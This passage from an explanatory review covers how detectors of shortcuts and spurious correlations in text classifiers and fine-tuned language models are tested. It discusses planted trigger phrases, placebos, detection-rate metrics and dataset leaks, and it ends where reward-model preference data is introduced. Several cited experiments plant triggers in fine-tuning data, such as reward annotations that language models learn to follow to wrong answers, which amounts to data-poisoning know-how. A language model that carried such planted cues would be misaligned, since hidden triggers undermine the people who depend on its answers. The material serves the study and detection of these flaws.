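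Idahl and colleagues suggest a simpler check: whether the model does much worse than a normally trained one on the original test data. This would have failed here because Bastings and colleagues' models lost at most 0.6 percentage points on average on the unaltered test sets, which never contain the invented words. Even with the "movie" shortcut, a drop from 93% to 47.5% on 3.3% of the texts would lower overall accuracy by only 1.5 points.

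Zhang and colleagues kept their test sets free of planted phrases and did not build a synthetic test set. They write that the phrases had little effect on test accuracy, although their abstract reports a decline of 18.8% on MultiRC. They cite the faithfulness of DISCO's own rules as evidence that the models learned the phrases. This provides no evidence about phrases that DISCO fails to report, where it is needed most.

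The 100% criterion works only when the shortcut fully determines the label. With a label bias of 60%, a model that always followed the phrase would get 40% of the affected training texts wrong, so it does better to give the phrase a little weight and also use the rest of the text. A more suitable check is to reverse the correlation and measure how far accuracy falls, as Zhou and colleagues did for every shortcut in their benchmark. The table shows their results for BERT and the word "honestly" in Yelp reviews. Both test sets use full-strength correlations, whatever the value of λ in training.

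| λ in training | Contamination rate | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 63.4% | 36.4% | 27.0 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 62.8% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 30% | 61.4% | 58.6% | 2.8 |

At λ = 0.6 the model had almost stopped using the word, although the word still appeared in 30% of the training reviews and predicted a high rating just as strongly. A detector that reported nothing for that model would be close to correct.

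The same planted word can also affect two models very differently, so each model should be checked separately. At λ = 1, reversing the correlation lowered the score of Llama2-7b, a much larger model than BERT, by only 4.6 points on Yelp. On an emotion dataset, it lowered Llama2-7b's score by 48.9 points and BERT's by 71.2.

### Planting shortcuts in larger language models

The 2021 benchmarks used models that are very small by current standards. More recent experiments plant shortcuts in post-training data, which is used to turn a general language model into an assistant or adapt it to a task. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues compared contamination rates of 10% and 90% using Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, 2025).

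They planted two kinds of pattern. In what they call feature ambiguity, the correct answers contain an irrelevant extra, such as a date, that the wrong answers lack. In distributional narrowness, the training examples cover only a small part of the task, such as arithmetic problems whose answers all lie between 1 and 5. They made nine datasets, covering questions about documents, arithmetic and instructions with constraints. They trained each model on each dataset with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate correct answers, and with DPO and KTO, which train it on preferred and rejected answers. With two contamination rates, this produced 162 trained models.

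More contamination lowered accuracy on some tasks but not others. Accuracy fell sharply when the preferred response to every affected document question was "no answer". In arithmetic it stayed about the same or rose slightly. On two of the instruction tasks, it was too low throughout for the comparison to be very informative.

Shuieh and colleagues measured only how well the models did the task on a wider range of questions. They did not add or remove the planted pattern at test time, and they had no models trained on clean data for comparison. Where accuracy stayed level, the model may have ignored the pattern or learned it without losing accuracy on these questions. The patterns are also mostly in the answers the model learns to write, whereas a text classifier's shortcuts are in its input.

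In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into texts of one class. They then fine-tuned models of up to 24 billion parameters to classify the texts, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. In one experiment, every training text of one class contained a single date. When they put a date into all 25,000 test texts, the model assigned 24,686 of them to that class. The training labels were all correct, so a model can learn to rely on an inserted date even when it could have predicted every label without it.

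Their other measure is the difference in accuracy between test texts with the planted words in the usual class and test texts without them. With half of one class affected, this difference was 20.1 points for their smallest model and 0.95 for Llama-3-8B at the same LoRA setting. This measure is less informative because it can't exceed the model's error rate on clean texts. A model that already classifies 97% of clean reviews correctly could gain at most 3 points, even if it followed the planted word every time. Putting the word into texts of the other class avoids this limit.

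Deleting texts works with these models too. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) filtered a set of restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a high sentiment score and the others never did. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the reviews and tested it on data with the opposite correlation, where its accuracy dropped. The shortcut is a topic, which reviewers can mention in many ways. To make it easier to learn, they tagged each review with the topics it mentions, and these tags also make the shortcut easy for a phrase miner to find. They also ran a version without tags, in which the topic was food.

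Jia and Wu (2026) ran the most thorough check on what a model learned, in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with "(Reward: 5)" printed beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. At test time they moved the high reward to a wrong option and changed nothing else. The models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models trained without the annotation. A nonsense word, "Florp", worked as well as "Reward". When the test questions had no annotations, the models trained with them answered 72–78% correctly on average, so an ordinary test would have shown little sign of the problem.

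Jia and Wu also varied how often the annotation marked the correct option in training, which corresponds to label bias. In an experiment with Qwen3-8B on science questions, three models trained with an annotation that was always right followed it to a wrong option 94.6% of the time on average. When the annotation was right only half the time in training, the rate was 5.3%. Every training question had an annotation, and with four options, one that is right half the time is still twice as accurate as a random guess. Yet the models learned almost no dependence on it, so a benchmark that counted it as a planted shortcut would penalise a detector for correctly leaving it out.

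## Measuring the detection rate

The detection rate is the share of planted shortcuts that a method reports:

detection rate = planted shortcuts reported / planted shortcuts

Zhang and colleagues call this the retention rate, and it is a form of recall. Where possible, both counts should leave out any shortcut the model never learned.

A high detection rate is easy to get if false alarms aren't penalized. A program that listed every frequent phrase with its most common label would find nearly every planted shortcut, along with hundreds of irrelevant phrases.

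### False alarms

Precision is the usual measure of false alarms:

precision = correct rules reported / all rules reported

Precision measured on planted data is only a lower limit, because rules that nobody planted may still be correct. If DISCO reported its 154 Movies rules plus eight planted phrases, and only the planted phrases counted as correct, precision would be 8/162, or about 5%.

Another approach is to run the detector on a clean copy of the data as well. Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, did this with series of measurements such as heart recordings. They added a spike to the first point of every training series in one class, and trained one model on the original data and one on the altered data. Their detector scores how concentrated a model's sensitivity is on a single point in time, and flags any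 score above 0.15. It flagged 19 of the 24 altered datasets, a detection rate of 79%, and none of the 24 clean ones.

Both results depend on the threshold. The highest score on clean data was 0.146, just under the threshold, and Ibarra and colleagues don't mention using separate data to choose that threshold. Based on their published scores, a threshold of 0.10 would have caught 22 of the 24 altered datasets and raised false alarms on two clean ones. They also chose the 24 from a pool of 40 because the spike had visibly affected the model, so the 79% detection rate applies to shortcuts with a clear effect. In four of the altered datasets, the detector also flagged the class that had no spike.

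Clean copies are less useful for rule mining in text because they still contain the dataset's own shortcuts. Also, a program can't report "gmina" if the word never appears in the reviews.

A placebo avoids both problems. In the running example, someone could insert one nonsense phrase into 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. The phrase would carry no information about the label, so any rule containing it would be a false alarm. A correlation filter should discard nearly all such phrases, so it would be worth also sending some directly to the test on the model.

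Alavi (2026, *Peel, Don't Whack*) used placebos to check a test of this kind on image classifiers. The test edits a suspected shortcut, for example by replacing a water background with a land one, and checks whether the model's score moves more than it does after a slight change in brightness or blur. For the placebos, Alavi replaced backgrounds with others of the same type, which should make little difference, but the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30. The images it used had extreme scores, which any large edit tends to move toward the middle.

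Alavi then required each real edit to have a larger effect than a placebo. In a check with fresh placebos, false confirmations fell from 14 of 64 to none, and all 34 real edits from the first round still passed. Alavi added the requirement after the results were known, so it needs a test on new data.

Ravuru and Srivastava evaluated UNMASK on natural patterns rather than planted ones, but they also ran a negative control on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb, where they expected the method to find nothing. The statistical filter selected ten words or groups of words from each set, with average odds ratios of about 5. Five from SST-2 and eight from IMDb occurred in enough texts for the removal test, and none of the 13 passed. Removing them lowered the model's probability by an average of only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDb.

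This is limited evidence that the editing alone doesn't move predictions much. It comes from one training run of BERT, and zero out of 13 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 25% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Also, most of the patterns were sentiment words, which a sentiment classifier presumably does use, rather than placebos, and the edited reviews still had to express the same sentiment in other ways.

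### Position in the list

People read a list of rules from the top, so it matters where the planted ones appear. Bastings and colleagues use two measures of position for the word rankings that salience methods produce:

- Precision at k is the share of the top k words that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of words in the shortcut.
- Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all of the shortcut's words.

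In the ordered-pair example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", a method that ranks "onea" first, "fun" second and "zeroa" third has a precision at 2 of 1/2 and a rank of 3.

Both measures also work for a list of rules. If someone plants eight phrases and six of them are among the top eight rules, precision at 8 is 0.75. If the last of the eight ranks 90th, a reader has to read 90 rules to find them all.

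### DISCO's results

Zhang and colleagues count a planted phrase as detected if DISCO's output contains the rule pairing that phrase with its label. They report the rates to two decimal places, and all match multiples of one eighth (0.12, 0.38, 0.62 and so on). This fits the eight phrases they list for each dataset, so the table gives the results as counts.

| Dataset | 20% contamination, 60% bias | 80% contamination, 60% bias | 20% contamination, 90% bias | 80% contamination, 90% bias |
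|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| SST-2 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| MultiRC | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Total | 4 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 22 of 32 | 29 of 32 |

The 100% detection rate on MultiRC, which the abstract highlights, comes from the easiest of the four settings. DISCO also found every phrase in Movies and CLIMATE-FEVER in that setting, but only five of eight in SST-2. At 60% bias, it found one of eight in MultiRC and none in SST-2, whatever the contamination rate.

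Zhang and colleagues observe that high bias helps detection more than high contamination does. Across both contamination rates, DISCO found 51 of 64 phrases at 90% bias and 14 of 64 at 60%. Across both bias levels, it found 39 of 64 at 80% contamination and 26 of 64 at 20%. Movies is a partial exception, since raising either bias or contamination alone increased the count from zero to six.

### Why bias matters more than contamination

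Zhang and colleagues don't explain this result, but two calculations that are not in their paper suggest why it happens.

One concerns NPMI, the score that DISCO uses to filter out weak correlations. Suppose two phrases, one for each label, share the contamination equally in a balanced dataset. With a contamination rate c and a label bias b, each phrase occurs in c/2 of the texts, and its score is

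NPMI = log₂(b/0.5) / −log₂(bc/2)

Raising the bias from 60% to 90% makes the numerator 3.2 times as large. The contamination rate has less effect because it appears only in the denominator, inside a logarithm. At 60% bias, quadrupling the contamination rate raises the score only from 0.06 to 0.13, which is below the 0.24 of a phrase with 20% contamination and 90% bias.

A phrase passes DISCO's insertion test if inserting it raises the average prediction from about 0.5 to more than 0.7. If the model gives the phrase exactly the weight that the data justify, and the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the text within each label, inserting it multiplies the odds of its label by b/(1 − b), where b is the phrase's bias. A 60% bias multiplies the odds by 1.5, which moves a 50–50 text to 0.60, while a 90% bias multiplies them by 9, which moves the text to 0.90. A phrase with 60% bias would therefore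 fail the test even if the model had learned it perfectly, however common the phrase was in training.

| Contamination | Bias | NPMI | Prediction after insertion | Phrases DISCO found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.06 | 0.60 | 4 of 32 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.60 | 10 of 32 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.90 | 22 of 32 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.90 | 29 of 32 |

The four settings rank in the same order by NPMI as by detection count. If all eight phrases shared the contamination, the NPMI scores would be lower (0.04, 0.06, 0.15 and 0.24), but the order would stay the same.

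Neither calculation predicts the exact counts, because every phrase in a given setting should have about the same score and a fixed cut-off would keep all or none. The 14 phrases that DISCO found at 60% bias must have passed the insertion test because the model reacted to them more strongly than the data justify, or because the garbled texts pushed its predictions in the right direction.

The model may also have learned very little about the phrases with 60% bias. If so, many of the apparent misses were correct decisions, but only testing each phrase separately on the model could show that.

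The SST-2 result remains hard to explain because neither calculation depends on the dataset. SST-2 sentences average about 20 words, so a four-word phrase makes up a large part of each text, which should make it easier for a model to learn. The insertion test is a likely cause, since it also rejected most of the SST-2 candidates from the unaltered data. The paper doesn't report how many planted phrases passed each stage, which would help settle the question.

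### How much the 100% supports

All eight phrases were detected, but eight is a small sample. If the phrases were independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 63% to 100%. They are not fully independent, because two begin with "acceptable" and three contain "hurricane" (once misspelled). Six of the eight phrases are the same in all three datasets, so adding the 16 successes from Movies and CLIMATE-FEVER would make the interval misleadingly narrow.

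The phrases also suit the search. Six of the eight contain exactly four words, the minimum length for Movies and for MultiRC passages.

The other two phrases, "acceptable retrieval conditional" and "acceptable fragmentation gross", each have only three words. With the stated settings, DISCO could not have reported either as a Movies rule, yet it scored eight out of eight on Movies. The program may have counted pieces of words instead of whole words, the experiment may have used a shorter minimum, or a longer phrase that contained the planted one may have counted as a match. Any of these would change what the detection rate means, and the paper doesn't say which applies.

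The paper also does not resolve the conflict between the 18.8% drop in its abstract and the minimal effect on test performance in its results section. The 18.8% figure appears only in the abstract, and the chart of test performance has no printed values. Both statements could be true if the drop occurred in one setting and the effect was small in the others. A large drop on test texts without planted phrases would suggest that the model had come to depend on the phrases and had learned the task less well as a result.

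The abstract also describes DISCO's ability to find planted shortcuts as "unmatched by any other method", but the experiment included no other method. Zhang and colleagues argue that existing methods weren't comparable, for example because one produces only single-word rules. They could have compared DISCO with a simpler program that reports every frequent phrase with its most common label. That program would almost certainly have found more than DISCO's 65 of 128, since a phrase planted in a tenth of the texts easily reaches the minimum support. DISCO's filters are worthwhile only if they remove enough false alarms to make up for the planted phrases they discard, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

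### What counts as a match

The planted phrase "contents gmina cornered hapoel" contains six phrases of two or more consecutive words:

- contents gmina cornered hapoel
- contents gmina cornered
- gmina cornered hapoel
- contents gmina
- gmina cornered
- cornered hapoel

All six occur in practically the same texts, so any score based on counts is the same for each, and a method could reasonably report any one. An exact matching rule like the one Zhang and colleagues describe counts only the full phrase as a detection, although anyone who read "gmina cornered" → negative would see at once that something was wrong with the data.

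Suppose a program reports five of eight planted phrases in full and only a fragment of each of two others. Its detection rate is 63% under exact matching and 88% if fragments count. Exact matching lowers the rate most for methods that remove redundant patterns, such as PREMISE and UNMASK, because a method that keeps one pattern to represent a phrase and its fragments may well keep a fragment.

Accepting every fragment is too lenient, though. "This review" is part of the planted phrase "this review is crawled", but it also occurs in ordinary reviews, and a program could report it for unrelated reasons. A better test would compare the texts that match the planted pattern with those that match the reported one. A rule could count as a detection if, for example, the texts that contain both patterns make up at least 90% of the texts that contain either. "Gmina cornered" would pass, and "this review"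 would fail if it were common elsewhere in the data.

Matching is even less certain when a method describes shortcuts in free text. Alavi used language models to propose shortcuts, such as "rural landscapes" or "watermarks", in five image datasets. Before running the search, Alavi fixed a list of keywords for each true shortcut and two matching rules. The strict rule accepted a plural only if the list contained it, while the lenient rule ignored plural endings.

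In the one run that covered all five datasets, the method succeeded on two under the strict rule and four under the lenient one. The output was the same, but the strict rule rejected "watermarks" and "animals" because the lists had "watermark" and "animal". Alavi had predicted success on at least four datasets, so the prediction held only under the lenient rule. Even the lenient rule rejected some good answers, such as "forested" and "coastal" for a background shortcut.

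The detection rate also depends on whether datasets or individual shortcuts are counted. Two of the datasets contained two shortcuts each, and the method had to find both to succeed on that dataset. A third dataset had two versions, and the method had to succeed on both. If each of the eight shortcuts counted separately, the same output would score five of eight under the strict rule and seven of eight under the lenient one.

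### Earlier results for salience methods

Before DISCO, Bastings and colleagues used planted words to compare four kinds of salience method:

- The gradient method measures how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. It has to combine many such responses into one score, either by taking their overall size (the L2 norm) or by averaging them, which lets positive and negative values cancel.
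- Gradient times input multiplies those responses by the word's own numbers before adding them up.
- Integrated gradients averages the responses over a series of steps from a blank input to the actual text.
- LIME is the word-hiding method that Zhang and colleagues compared with DISCO's rules.

The table gives precision at k, averaged over two sets of film reviews and one set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The integrated gradients results use the blank input that worked best for each model.

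| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, word in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single word | LSTM, word in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
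| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The gradient method with the L2 norm was nearly perfect for BERT, but it found only about half of the words in two-word shortcuts for the LSTM. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Success with single words also did not reliably predict success with pairs. For example, on the longer film reviews, gradient times input scored 1.00 for the LSTM with single words and 0.35 with words in context. Each result comes from a single training run, but most of these gaps are too large for that to matter much.

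A small change in how a method combines its numbers can also greatly affect its precision. For BERT on SST-2, averaging the responses instead of taking their overall size cut the gradient method's precision on single words from 0.99 to 0.41. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who averaged, identified single-word shortcuts in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time. Averaging can hardly be the whole explanation, because Bastings and colleagues still scored 0.41 with it.

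Methods with similar precision can differ in mean rank. With ordered pairs in the toxicity data, the two gradient methods had similar precision for the LSTM (0.56 with the L2 norm and 0.60 with the mean), but a reader would have to read an average of 13 words to find both planted words with the L2 norm, and 21 with the mean. A precision near 0.5 can mean that a method reliably finds one word of the pair but ranks the other low.

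These scores measure whether a method ranks the planted words highly, which is easier than noticing a shortcut without knowing what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) reports an experiment in which none of several explanation methods helped people detect a shortcut they had not been told about. The paper also introduces a false-alarm measure and finds that methods that score parts of the input can wrongly indicate that a model depends on a shortcut. A list of rules avoids part of this difficulty because it collects evidence from the whole dataset and names the pattern, but a reader still has to notice the right rule among the others.

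### What a detection-rate claim should state

- How many shortcuts the researchers planted, how many of them the model learned, and how they checked.
- The contamination rate and label bias of each shortcut, not just the total for all of them.
- The kind of pattern, and whether the method's length and support limits allow it to find that pattern.
- The matching rule, chosen before the experiment, and the score under a stricter and a looser one.
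- The number of rules the method reported, and the positions of the planted ones.
- How often the method reported placebo phrases.
- The thresholds at each stage, and which data the researchers used to choose them.
- The number of training runs, and a confidence interval for the rate.
- The score of a simple baseline, such as listing every frequent phrase with its most common label.

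## Judging a detector on real data

Researchers cannot calculate a detection rate on an unaltered dataset, so they rely on indirect evidence. They check whether a detector finds already documented artifacts, whether a model improves after they correct for the detector's rules, and whether the model fails on other data as the rules predict.

### Finding known artifacts again

UNMASK's ten MNLI patterns cover word overlap, negation and hypothesis length, all of which earlier researchers had documented. CivilComments allows a more precise check because people had labeled which comments mention each of eight identity groups. Without using these labels, Ravuru and Srivastava recovered every group except "male" and "female". The top ten entries in their PMI ranking were all insults, which are arguably genuine features of toxicity, and matched none of the groups.

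The comparison favors UNMASK more than it appears to. A PMI entry is a single word, while each UNMASK test can contain a list of words, and a group counted as recovered if a word for it appeared anywhere in the code. Four of the six identity tests concern race, so the six groups come from three topics: religion, race and sexual orientation. Still, the result shows a real weakness in ranking single words by PMI, because words closely tied to the label crowd out identity words, which have weaker links to it.

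Recovering known artifacts is weak evidence that a detector can find unknown ones, because the known ones are not a random sample. Researchers know about negation in NLI because simple counting reveals it, and a shortcut nobody has noticed is probably harder to find. Designers also build their detectors with the known cases in mind. The prompt used to get patterns from GPT-4o lists word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a test may measure, and these are two of the three artifacts that UNMASK recovered on MNLI.

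Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the search with another language model, gpt-oss-120b, and again found all three, so the method doesn't depend on GPT-4o. But both models were probably trained on the same papers about NLI, so the second result isn't independent confirmation. Failure on known artifacts is more informative than success, because a detector that missed negation in SNLI would clearly be flawed. A fairer test would use a dataset whose artifacts were discovered only after the language model's training data ended.

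### Accuracy after correction

If a detector's rules describe real shortcuts, a correction based on them should help the model on texts where the shortcuts mislead it. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of texts it handles worst. CivilComments has 16 groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments about each identity. Last-layer retraining retrains only the final layer of a trained network, using data with equal numbers of texts from each group.

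The detector's rules define the groups for retraining. Each pattern gives four: toxic and non-toxic comments, with and without the pattern. The identity marks serve only to score the result. Ravuru and Srivastava compared several ways of finding patterns, using BERT and three training runs for each:

| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy (± standard deviation) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
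| No correction | 59.0% ± 1.3 | 92.6% |
| PMI | 64.8% ± 6.9 | 90.4% |
| PMI with UNMASK's statistical filter | 68.2% ± 0.9 | 90.5% |
| Language-model proposals alone | 65.1% ± 4.2 | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% ± 1.9 | 91.0% |

UNMASK's row uses nine patterns and leaves out a tenth, interjections, which failed a stricter removal test on BERT. With all ten, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% ± 2.8, which cuts UNMASK's lead over the filtered PMI list from 3.7 points to 2.5. This comparison is fairer because the PMI list had no removal test. With only three runs each, a gap of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

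The PMI row raises a bigger doubt, because its list contained no identity words and still improved worst-group accuracy by 5.8 points. A likely reason is that making the groups equal in size makes half of the retraining comments toxic, whatever the pattern, while only a small minority of the original comments are toxic. A model retrained this way will label more comments toxic. That improves accuracy on toxic comments that mention Christians, the group on which the uncorrected model did worst, and would also explain why average accuracy fell in every corrected row. The comparison includes no run that balanced only the labels, so it can't show how much of UNMASK's 12.9-point gain came from finding the right patterns.

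The ranking also depends on the correction method. Product of experts trains the main model alongside a small one that sees only which patterns are present, so the main model gains little by learning what those patterns already predict. With this method, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% for UNMASK's patterns and 69.3% for PMI's. Compared with the average of the three simpler lists, UNMASK's patterns gave higher accuracy on all eight non-toxic groups and lower accuracy on all eight toxic ones. Ravuru and Srivastava infer that correcting with UNMASK's patterns weakened the link between identity and toxicity more, which reduced false alarms but let more abuse through. Averaged over the 16 groups, accuracy was 77.6% with UNMASK's patterns, 78.1% with PMI's and 77.7% with no correction. Correcting with either list mostly moved errors from one group to another, so accuracy after correction reflects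 both the quality of the detector and the side effects of the correction.

On MNLI, worst-group accuracy can fall even when a model relies less on the detected patterns. Last-layer retraining reduced the average effect of removing the confirmed patterns from BERT's input by 62%, so the model relied on them less. But its worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by the three labels with and without negation, fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Anyone who judged the detector by that score would conclude that its rules were harmful, even though they had correctly identified what the model was using.

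### When the bias survives the correction

A correction can also fail because a model learns the same shortcut in another way. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried to remove thousands of single-word correlations at once in NLI and similar sentence-pair tasks, where no single word should reveal the label.

They gave each training pair i a weight qᵢ, chosen so that every label would have an equal share of the weight among the pairs containing any given word:

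(total weight of pairs with the word and the label) / (total weight of pairs with the word) = 1 / (number of labels)

With thousands of words, the weights could only approximate this. The table shows how far a label's actual share is from its target share on average, in percentage points. The two-word figures come from 200 random phrases per dataset. QNLI pairs a question with a sentence that may answer it.

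| Dataset | Words balanced | Single words, before | Single words, after | Two-word phrases, before | Two-word phrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |

On MNLI the weights made the single-word imbalance worse, so Serrano and colleagues dropped it.

They then trained RoBERTa-large on the reweighted data and took the 50 or so words most closely tied to each label. For test pairs containing these words, they compared the model's accuracy on pairs with the word's usual label and on pairs with a different label. They used a permutation test to calculate how likely a gap this large would be if the errors fell at random. Reweighting weakened the evidence of bias but left it overwhelming, with the probability rising from at most 2.2 × 10⁻²³ to about 10⁻¹⁴ on SNLI and from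 at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ on QQP.

QNLI was the exception. RoBERTa-large showed only mixed evidence of bias before the reweighting and none after it. But an LSTM trained from scratch on the reweighted QNLI data was clearly biased, so the data still contained a bias that a model could learn. The LSTMs were not pre-trained, so pre-training cannot be the only source of the bias.

Serrano and colleagues suggest that the two-word phrases are part of the explanation. In the running example, someone could balance the word "book" by giving more weight to negative reviews that contain "the book". "Book" alone would then carry no information about the label, but "this book" would still predict a positive review just as well, and a model could learn the association from that phrase.

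The test has limits. Its probability measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the bias, and even an unbiased model would show some of the gap if pairs with unusual labels are harder. Serrano and colleagues give "favorite" in SNLI as a possible case. The premises describe photographs, which seldom show what anyone likes best, so most hypotheses with that word are neutral and the exceptions may be of poor quality. Still, the experiment shows that correction can fail even when the list of spurious words is correct, so a model that stays biased doesn't necessarily mean the list is wrong.

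### Failure on other data

By definition, a shortcut fails when the data change, so testing a model on a second dataset is the most direct way to check whether it uses one. This test doesn't show which shortcut is responsible, but a detector's rules can help identify it, because each rule predicts how the model should fail.

Haroon's Urdu fake-news classifier, trained on one set of articles, labelled nearly all the longer articles in a second set fake. A rule such as "more than 75 words → fake" would have predicted this. Length was of little use in the second set, so a model trained there should have less trouble with the first, and one did classify 77.3% of the first set correctly.

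Haroon ran the same experiment on two English fake-news datasets, WELFake and ISOT. Each model had an accuracy of at least 98.8% on its own dataset and about 50% on the other. However, the table lists macro F1 scores (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 0.006 and 0.251 for these transfers. On balanced data such as ISOT, 50% accuracy implies a macro F1 of at least 0.33. A score of 0.006 would mean the model got nearly every article wrong, which would suggest swapped label codes rather than a shortcut. The Urdu table has a similar inconsistency, but there the counts of predicted labels confirm the collapse.

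For sarcasm, Haroon used forum posts and tweets. A model trained on the posts scored 78.7% on other posts and 64.0% on tweets. Sarcastic posts averaged 42 words, compared with 56 for the rest, and tweets averaged 14. A model that relied mainly on length would therefore have called nearly every tweet sarcastic and been right about 48% of the time. The trained model did better than that, so length was evidently not its main cue. The paper describes the reverse test both as a repeated collapse and as a run that a technical error prevented, so that test provides no usable result.

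ISOT is one of the most widely used fake-news datasets, and published classifiers often exceed 99% accuracy on it. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined what lies behind that figure. All 21,417 real articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. A simple linear classifier based on words and word pairs reached 99.1%. Verma found three leaks:

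- The dataset's subject field reveals the label perfectly, because real and fake articles have no subjects in common.
- The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- Of the test articles, 19.4% also appeared word for word in the training set.

Closing all three leaks lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981, and also deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights lowered it only to 0.926. The words that counted most included "said" and the names of weekdays for real articles, and "video" and "getty" (from photo credits) for fake ones. These words reflect publishers' habits and have nothing to do with whether a story is true.

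This is a difficult case for rule mining. Any miner would correctly report "Reuters" → real, but removing the word lowers F1 by half a point because the agency's style is spread over thousands of other words. Ten correct rules would describe only a small part of what the classifier uses.

Verma also trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The share of fake articles differed between the two sets, so Verma resampled the test articles to correct for this. F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.943 for the linear classifier and from 0.999 to 0.689 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The stronger model had learned the publishers' styles more thoroughly, so its F1 fell further when they changed. Its validation score of 0.9995 didn't reveal this weakness because the validation articles covered the same subjects as the training articles. Splitting the articles by date made almost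 no difference, probably because the publishers' styles were stable over the period.

On LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political claims, none of Verma's models matched the 56.4% accuracy of always answering "real". The claims average 18 words, while the ISOT articles average 415, so the change of format may partly explain the failure, as Verma acknowledges.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, controlled which cue changed by building shortcuts into 16 misinformation datasets, and tested seven classifiers. In some experiments they selected texts so that, for example, negative sentiment went with misinformation in training and with true reports in the test. In others they had a language model rewrite the texts to create such a link. When the label was linked to a formal or informal tone, the average accuracy of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. Accuracy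 that far below 50% means the classifier was relying on the tone. Training on texts with a sentiment link also improved DeBERTa's performance on ordinary sentiment datasets, by up to 26.7%.

These results show how readily classifiers learn a deliberately added shortcut, but not that the original datasets contain one. In Pheme, a collection of rumours, Wan and colleagues found that sentiment, style and topic were distributed similarly in true and false items. Some of the selected test sets seem tiny, since scores such as 30.0% and 90.0% are consistent with a set of ten texts.

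### Ranking attributes before auditing a model

The audits of length and publisher depended on someone thinking to check those properties. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a procedure that ranks possible shortcuts before anyone audits a model. It calculates two scores for each attribute recorded alongside the texts, such as the clinic that a medical note came from.

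Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y, or how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for the number of categories. Detectability is how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the text alone. An attribute that scores high on both is a risk because it helps predict the label and a classifier can infer it from the text.

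Suppose the 400 reviews with "this book" are exactly those from the fan site, and each review's source was recorded. The site's utility would be only about 0.012 bits because it supplies just 4% of the reviews. Its detectability would be very high. A model might also predict the site from a review's enthusiasm, so G-AUDIT would train one predictor on the positive reviews and another on the negative ones. It skips this step if the label is a consequence of the text, because splitting the reviews by label could then create a false association.

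Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to 5,201 excerpts from medical records, which people had labelled for stigmatising language. The attributes were race, sex and clinical specialty. Specialty had the highest utility in two of the three tasks. A classifier that used specialty could still treat patients differently by sex or race, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

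The ranking covers only recorded attributes, so it would not reveal a cue like "nobody" in SNLI. Drenkow and colleagues also leave it to experts to decide whether a high-ranking attribute is a reasonable feature. But the ranking provides an independent comparison for a detector. On ISOT, the subject field would have the highest possible utility, and a detector that reported no rule related to the two groups of publishers would have missed the main problem.

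### Preference data for reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. It learns from examples of preferred and rejected answers, so a shortcut in those examples could end up shaping how the chatbot writes. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK's search and statistical filter on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. These are some of the patterns they found:

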